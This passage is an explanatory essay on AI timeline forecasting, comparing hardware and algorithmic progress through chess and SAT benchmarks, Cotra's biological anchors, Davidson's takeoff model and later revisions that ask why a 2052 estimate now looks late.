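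*Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010), a summary of a talk he gave with Shulman, gives rough figures for this imbalance. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold. At the time, Sandberg drew a gloomier conclusion, because AI had not improved nearly as much. He suspected that the real limit was a series of rare insights, each of which had to wait for earlier experiments. Ten thousand people probably cannot do in one year what a thousand can do in ten.

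Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, found a gap in Shulman's argument. A research team that never grows still keeps making discoveries, so slow growth in labor does not mean slow growth in knowledge. She also doubted that computing power could make up for missing ideas, and asked whether any amount of scaling could make chatbots like Eliza, a simple program from the 1960s, competitive with GPT-3.

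Mark Xu, another AI researcher, proposed a way to reconcile the two views. In his view, more computing power improves every algorithm within a certain range, and beyond that range the gains shrink. Old and new algorithms perform about equally well with little computing power, and the main benefit of a new algorithm is that it can use more. Kosoy replied that today's algorithms might then reach the point of shrinking gains too, and that nobody knows how much computing power their successors will need.

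Experiments on language models support much of what Xu and Shulman said. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. They attributed 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and to a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data used to train it. The benefits of both changes grow with scale.

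These results also suggest that researchers with small computers could easily have overlooked a very good idea, because its advantage would have looked small. But the models in the experiments were tiny by current standards, and the figures for 2023 are extrapolations. Ideas also still matter, since somebody had to invent the transformer.

### Old chess programs on new computers

Chess allows a more direct comparison of hardware and software, because programs from different decades can play each other. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano (2021) offered prizes for such experiments after a discussion with Shulman.

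A programmer named Hippke tested how the chess program Stockfish performs with less computing power. In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Christiano used the results to estimate what it would have taken to win the 1995 computer chess championship. With modern software, a team could have won using about a fiftieth of the computation that the winner, Fritz, used. With modern hardware and the old software, it could have won for less than a thousandth of what Fritz's computing cost. By this measure, hardware had improved much more than software.

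The result reverses if the goal is to play as well as the best programs of 2015. Better software then matters far more than hardware, because old programs gain less and less from extra computing power, and in practice nobody can scale them up to that strength.

Hippke tried to measure the gap between old and new chess programs in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) by playing Stockfish against Rebel, which had won the championship in 1992. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so the gap was too large to measure that way. Hippke then compared two versions of Stockfish, from 2013 and 2021. The older one needed 32 times as much computation to match the newer one, while good desktop processors had become only about eight times as fast. Hippke credited hardware with 30–50% of the improvement in play over those eight years and algorithms with 50–70%. The games were played very quickly,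 so the split might differ at a slower pace.

Other kinds of software give similar results. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, studied programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. It compared 20-year-old programs on new computers with new programs on 20-year-old computers, and found that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

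No existing program has reached the level of performance that AGI requires. Aiming for that level is like trying to play 2015-level chess with 1995 software, where extra hardware was of little use without new ideas. The analogy is imperfect, because today's neural networks make far better use of extra computation than old chess programs did. In 2021 Yudkowsky mostly expected the GPT design to level off not far beyond GPT-3, however large developers made it. Language models have since gone far beyond that level, though the gains came from better training methods as well as more computing power.

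### Running a mind and training one

Even a developer with the right algorithm needs enough computing power to train the system. To train a neural network, a computer runs it on an example, measures the error, slightly adjusts the strengths of its connections and moves on to the next example. The total computation is the amount needed for one step multiplied by the number of steps, which can run into the trillions. The trained system can then run on a much smaller machine.

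Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and the speed of LineShine, the fastest supercomputer, show how large the difference can be:

- Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, so a brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in that time.
- LineShine, at 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, could perform the same number of operations in about five days.
- If training an AGI takes 10³⁰ FLOP, a round number in the range that later forecasts consider, LineShine would need about 14,000 years.

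A machine can therefore be 2,200 times as fast as a brain and still be far too slow to create a program that does what a brain does. Even a supercomputer a thousand times as fast as LineShine would need 14 years to create one. On these numbers, the objection is wrong to use the brain's speed as the threshold.

The 10³⁰ figure is much less certain than the arithmetic. A person's first 30 years of learning take only a millionth as much computation. People start with a brain shaped by evolution, and they may learn by better methods than AI developers have found. If developers could reproduce both advantages, five days on LineShine might be enough for training. The computation needed for training therefore depends heavily on what developers know, as Yudkowsky said of computing requirements in general.

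Yudkowsky did not blame Moravec for ignoring the computation needed for training in 1988. At the time, programmers wrote a chess program and ran it, and nobody could yet get much out of training large neural networks. Researchers did not come to expect training to take thousands or even billions of times as much computation as running the trained system until deep learning took over.

By 1998, however, Moravec expected training to need bigger machines than the robots themselves would carry. He imagined computers at the factory, "maybe supercomputers with 1,000 times the power" of those that fit in a robot, learning from large sets of examples. The manufacturer would then copy the results into many weaker robots. If each robot matched his estimate of the brain, about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, the factory's computer would run at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and perform about 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. Moravec was broadly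 right about how companies would make AI, but if training takes 10³⁰ FLOP, his factory's computer would be a million times too slow to finish in a year.

### Can hardware still give a date?

The reply works well against the claim that fast supercomputers without AGI prove hardware unimportant, but it gives less support to the original dates. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) sets out the argument behind those dates in two steps: cheap computers will outpace the brain within several decades, and somebody will then probably develop the software within two more decades. Only the first step comes from a hardware trend. The second is a judgment about how hard the software is, and a forecaster who thought it harder could just as reasonably estimate five decades.

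Moravec's dates show how much this judgment matters. In his 1998 example, AI could arrive in the year an ordinary workstation became fast enough. That April he told Villa that he was happy to work patiently "towards AI around 2020." A year later he gave the date as 2050. His estimate of the brain's computing power had not changed, so the 30-year difference must have come from something other than the hardware requirement.

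A forecaster can do better by directly estimating the total computation needed to train an AGI. This keeps Moravec's method of extending a trend in computing until it reaches a threshold, but uses this total as the threshold instead of the speed of one brain. The new threshold is more relevant and much harder to estimate. It also falls whenever somebody finds a better way to train, so the forecast needs a trend for algorithms as well as one for hardware.

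If software or training is holding AI back, unused hardware also gives no reason to expect it to arrive slowly. Sandberg argued that the later the software comes, the more spare computing power there will be to run it. If each human-level program needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, LineShine could run about 2,200 at once. A machine fast enough to perform 10³⁰ FLOP in a year could run about 32 million as soon as training was finished.

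## How do later forecasts count training and better algorithms?

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, based her forecast of transformative AI (TAI) on the total computation needed to train it. She linked TAI to a jump in world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. That is a different standard from AGI, though later forecasters have used her numbers for both. According to the research institute Epoch AI, her approach is appealing because, if computation is a key bottleneck, forecasters can track a quantity they know how to measure.

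### From a brain's speed to a training total

Cotra still began with the brain, but its speed only told her how big the AI system would have to be. The estimate has four steps:

1. **Speed.** She took the brain to perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, in line with Carlsmith's estimate, and assumed that an AI built with 2020 designs would need ten times as much, or 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of thinking at human pace.
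2. **Size.** A neural network's parameters are the adjustable numbers that it learns. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and she expected 0.1 to 10 inputs per second to be enough. This implies 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. Her central value was 3 × 10¹⁴, close to the number of synapses in the brain.
3. **Amount of data.** Bigger networks need more training examples. In her main cases, the number of examples grows roughly with the number of parameters raised to the power 0.8.
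4. **Length of each example.** Some skills give feedback at once, such as predicting the next word. Others, such as carrying out a long project, may take months or years to show whether the system did well. Cotra called this length the horizon.

Multiplying these together gives the total:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP per second of thinking, H is the horizon in seconds, and P is the number of parameters. K and α describe how the number of examples grows with P.

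The horizon was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. She found anything from one second to several years plausible, and a year is about 30 million seconds, so her central estimates run from about 10³¹ FLOP for short horizons to about 10³⁸ for long ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, even the low estimate amounts to 10¹⁵ seconds of experience, or about 32 million years.

Uncertainty about the brain's computing power matters even more in this method. A model that does more computation per second is also bigger and needs more training data, so Cotra estimates that a tenfold error in computation per second becomes roughly a hundredfold error in total training computation.

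### Seven possibilities and a date

Cotra described six "biological anchors", quantities from biology that might indicate how much computation training takes. She gave each a probability, for a total of 90%, and left 10% for the possibility that all six are too low.

| Anchor | Assumption about training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Resembles the 10²⁴ FLOP a brain performs by about age 32, adjusted upward | 5% |
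| Short horizon | A network running at about ten times the brain's FLOP/s learns from examples lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | The data needed depends on the size of the human genome, about 7.5 × 10⁸ bytes | 10% |
| Medium horizon | The same network learns from examples lasting hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same network learns from examples lasting months or years | 15% |
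| Evolution | Takes as much computation as all animal brains have performed since the first neurons, about 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
| None of these | Takes more than the evolution anchor | 10% |

Tiny worms account for most of the computation in the evolution figure. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each with a nervous system performing 10⁴ FLOP/s, and multiplied their combined rate by the 10¹⁶ seconds since neurons appeared.

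All these totals assume the algorithms of 2020. To get a date, Cotra projected how much developers would spend on a training run and how many FLOP a dollar would buy, then multiplied the two to find the largest run they could afford. The forecast date is when that run meets the requirement, which falls as algorithms improve. *Biological Anchors*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives her results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

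Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the method, but in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* he defended it as a way to set bounds on when transformative AI might arrive.

### Training runs have passed a human lifetime

Cotra's lifetime anchor is open to a new version of the objection. A brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP while a person grows up. Companies have used far more than that to train a single model, yet there is still no AGI.

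The figures support this. In 2019 the largest training run was for AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft II, at about 10²³ FLOP. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI from Epoch AI, reports that the largest run by the start of 2025 was for Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released that February, exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, or a hundred lifetimes of brain computation.

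Developers rarely publish these numbers, and growth has been uneven. Estimates for GPT-5, which came out later in 2025, are only about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues cite long-run growth of 4.1 times a year for notable models. If the largest runs have grown at that rate since GPT-4.5, they now use about 10²⁷ FLOP, or a thousand lifetimes.

Cotra had expected the raw lifetime figure to be too low. GPT-3 had already trained on the equivalent of about 100 human lifetimes of text, and AlphaStar had practiced for 10,000 lifetimes, yet neither was close to transformative. Babies may also be born with useful assumptions about faces, language and physics that an AI would have to learn. She raised the middle of her estimate by a factor of 1,000, to about 10²⁷ FLOP, and called the size of the increase somewhat arbitrary.

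She then used the absence of transformative AI as evidence. She reasoned that if a run between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP were enough, some rich company would probably have paid for it already. She ruled out anything below AlphaStar's total and lowered the probability of values up to 10²⁷, cutting the lowest values most. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, but hardly affected the others.

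The same reasoning applies more strongly today. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year, a rate discussed below, GPT-4.5's 10²⁶ FLOP were equivalent to about 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is beyond even the adjusted middle of the lifetime anchor. The objection therefore counts strongly against this anchor, but Cotra had given it only 5%, so dropping it would barely change her forecast. Most of her probability is on totals that no training run has reached, so the objection does not apply to most of the forecast, but nobody has been able to test that part either.

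The lifetime figure also suggests how much better algorithms could become. GATE notes that it is 12 orders of magnitude below a later estimate of the computation needed to train an AGI, but cautiously assumes by default that algorithms could improve at most 100,000-fold from their 2025 level.

### AI that helps to build AI

Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) kept the idea of a training threshold but changed the assumptions about how quickly developers approach it. Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, estimated that training AGI would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. By AGI he meant AI that can readily do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.

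Cotra assumed steady improvement in hardware and algorithms. Davidson made both depend on research spending, which he expected to grow as AI became more useful. He also assumed that AI would gradually take over research. His best guess was that automating all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much "effective compute" as automating 20% of them. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms.

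On these figures, AI reaches the 20% mark at 10³² FLOP. Davidson expected AI to be doing at least 20% of the cognitive work in AI research by then, which would make research about 1.3 times as fast. At 40%, it would be about 1.8 times as fast. The speedup grows as AI takes over more of the work, and in his simulations it shortened the time from 20% to full automation by a factor of about 2.5.

Davidson also thought that spare hardware could partly make up for too little training. If nobody can train an AGI by about 2035, there will be enough computers to run hundreds of millions of the best AI systems of the time. Developers could have them reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. He thought this alone could bring AGI forward by about five years.

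GATE adds a model of the whole economy, in which automation increases output and some of that output pays for more AI. It takes its threshold of 10³⁶·⁵ effective FLOP, with a range of 10³³ to 10⁴¹, from Cotra. However, Cotra's estimate was for the algorithms of 2020, while GATE measures effective FLOP against those of 2025 and appears to use her number without converting it. If algorithms improved threefold each year, converting it would make the requirement about 240 times smaller and bring the forecast date forward.

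*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) bases its threshold on tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rather than on the brain. METR measures how long software tasks take a skilled person and finds the longest ones that AI can usually complete. The developers, who include the forecasters Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, extend the trend in task length to the point at which they think AI could replace a company's entire coding staff, and work out how much effective compute that would take. They then model how AI would take over the rest of AI research.

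This threshold is based on measured abilities, but forecasters still have to guess what task length is enough. The forecast is also sensitive to the rest of the model. The April 2025 version gave 2027 to 2028 for AI that codes better than people, and the December version gives 2032. The developers attribute most of the change to modeling better how AI speeds up research. Lifland's own median for when coding would be automated was 2032, with a 10% chance by mid-2027 and a 10% chance after 2085.

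### Why 2052 now looks late

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) reports that Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6 times a year, but it grew about 10.7 times. Physical computation alone grew 3.6 times a year, coincidentally the rate they had expected for effective compute, and algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient each year.

Small differences in a yearly rate add up over decades. Suppose developers have 12 orders of magnitude to cover, roughly the distance from the largest runs of 2020 to Davidson's threshold. The number of years is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth:

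- At 3.6 times a year, it takes 12 ÷ 0.556, or about 22 years.
- At 10.7 times a year, it takes 12 ÷ 1.03, or about 12 years.

Starting from 2020, these rates give dates of about 2042 and 2032. The example assumes constant growth, but spending cannot keep multiplying every year for decades. A model in which spending growth slows gives later dates.

Cotra had assumed that algorithms would improve by a factor of only about 1.3 a year. That underestimate accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7, measured on a logarithmic scale. She had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the forecast.

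Cotra's main source was a 2020 study in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much computation later image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, the leading program of 2012. By 2019 the best one needed 44 times less, which means the requirement fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Cotra chose a lower rate because researchers can work directly on a standard test but not on transformative AI, which nobody has built. If she had kept 1.7, she would have expected effective compute to grow about 4.7 times a year and to take 18 years to grow by 12 orders of magnitude. Her lower rate therefore accounts for about four of the ten years' difference.

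Alexander blames much of the rest on the choice of test. Matching AlexNet had become easy, and researchers had already found the simplest improvements. He says algorithms improved much faster at the frontier, where models attempt harder tasks.

Much of Alexander's comparison comes from John Crox, who updated Davidson's model in 2025 with newer data from Epoch AI. Crox's main figures are about 12 times a year, against 2.5 in Davidson's original model. Both Crox and Alexander estimate that algorithms improved about threefold a year, but Crox used a higher rate for physical computation, 4 to 5 times a year. He took the 2.5 from the settings of Davidson's online model, while Alexander's 3.6 comes from a separate comparison of Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions.

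Crox's update moved the forecast date for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to about 2030. Correcting the growth rates moved it only to late 2034, although Alexander attributes the whole change to those corrections. The rest came from Crox's estimate that the AI of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, from which he inferred that full automation would take about 2 × 10³² FLOP instead of 10³⁶. He acknowledged that this revision was more debatable than the corrections to the growth rates.

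### Did the anchors mean anything?

Alexander concluded that the method was sound but that one bad number had spoiled the result. He noted that using only the medium-horizon anchor would hardly change Cotra's date, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out.

A critic who replied to him in 2026 rejected this defense. Averaging rough estimates helps when they measure the same thing and their errors are independent, but not when they have no real connection to the answer. The critic's main example was the evolution anchor, since the computation performed by worms seems to have little to do with how humans became intelligent. The critic argued that if Cotra's way of choosing anchors could produce that one, there was reason to distrust the others. Yudkowsky had made a similar complaint about biological comparisons and had expected AI sooner than Cotra did.

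The comparison with actual growth rates shows that Cotra underestimated how fast effective compute would grow. It cannot settle this dispute, because it does not test whether 10³⁶ FLOP is the right target. Alexander supports the corrected model on the grounds that its date, around 2030, agrees with what many forecasters now believe. Only the arrival of AGI, or continued failure to build it well beyond the threshold, would test the target.

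The critic also argued that progress no longer follows the trend Cotra relied on. Since 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before they answer, which uses more computation each time they run. The critic said each earlier GPT model used about 100 times as much training computation as the one before. GPT-5 used perhaps two or three times as much as GPT-4, yet AI kept improving quickly. Yudkowsky had predicted that new methods would upset forecasts of this kind.

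Alexander accepted that reasoning models had changed the trend, but thought the effect too small to explain Cotra's error. An estimate cited by Gundlach and colleagues supports him: the switch to reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in training computation. That is about one year of progress at 10.7 times a year, or nearly two years at the rate Cotra expected. But the estimate dates from 2025, and developers have done much more reasoning training since.

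### Do algorithms improve without bigger computers?

These forecasts treat hardware and algorithms as separate trends and multiply them. That is hard to reconcile with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the largest gains from algorithms grow with scale.

An earlier study estimated that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. For small training runs, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold improvement. For runs of the size that leading developers used in 2023, they extrapolated a gain of about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year. This difference between small and large runs could help explain why the AlexNet study found slow progress, since it measured the computation needed to match a fairly small program from 2012.

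The measured rate also depends on which design is used as the baseline. In one example, Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models that all use the same modern design. The models' efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with the older LSTM design, but stays constant at twice that of a standard transformer. The apparent growth comes entirely from using more computation, because the design never changes.

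A rate of 2.1 would still not support Cotra's date. Combined with 3.6-fold growth in physical computation, it gives 7.6-fold growth a year, and 12 orders of magnitude would take about 14 years. A slowdown in spending or chip production is a greater risk to these forecasts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that computation, data and algorithmic efficiency could plausibly keep growing at near their historical rates for another five years. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a slowdown in computation would also slow algorithmic progress, and AGI would arrive later than predicted by forecasts that treat the two trends as independent.
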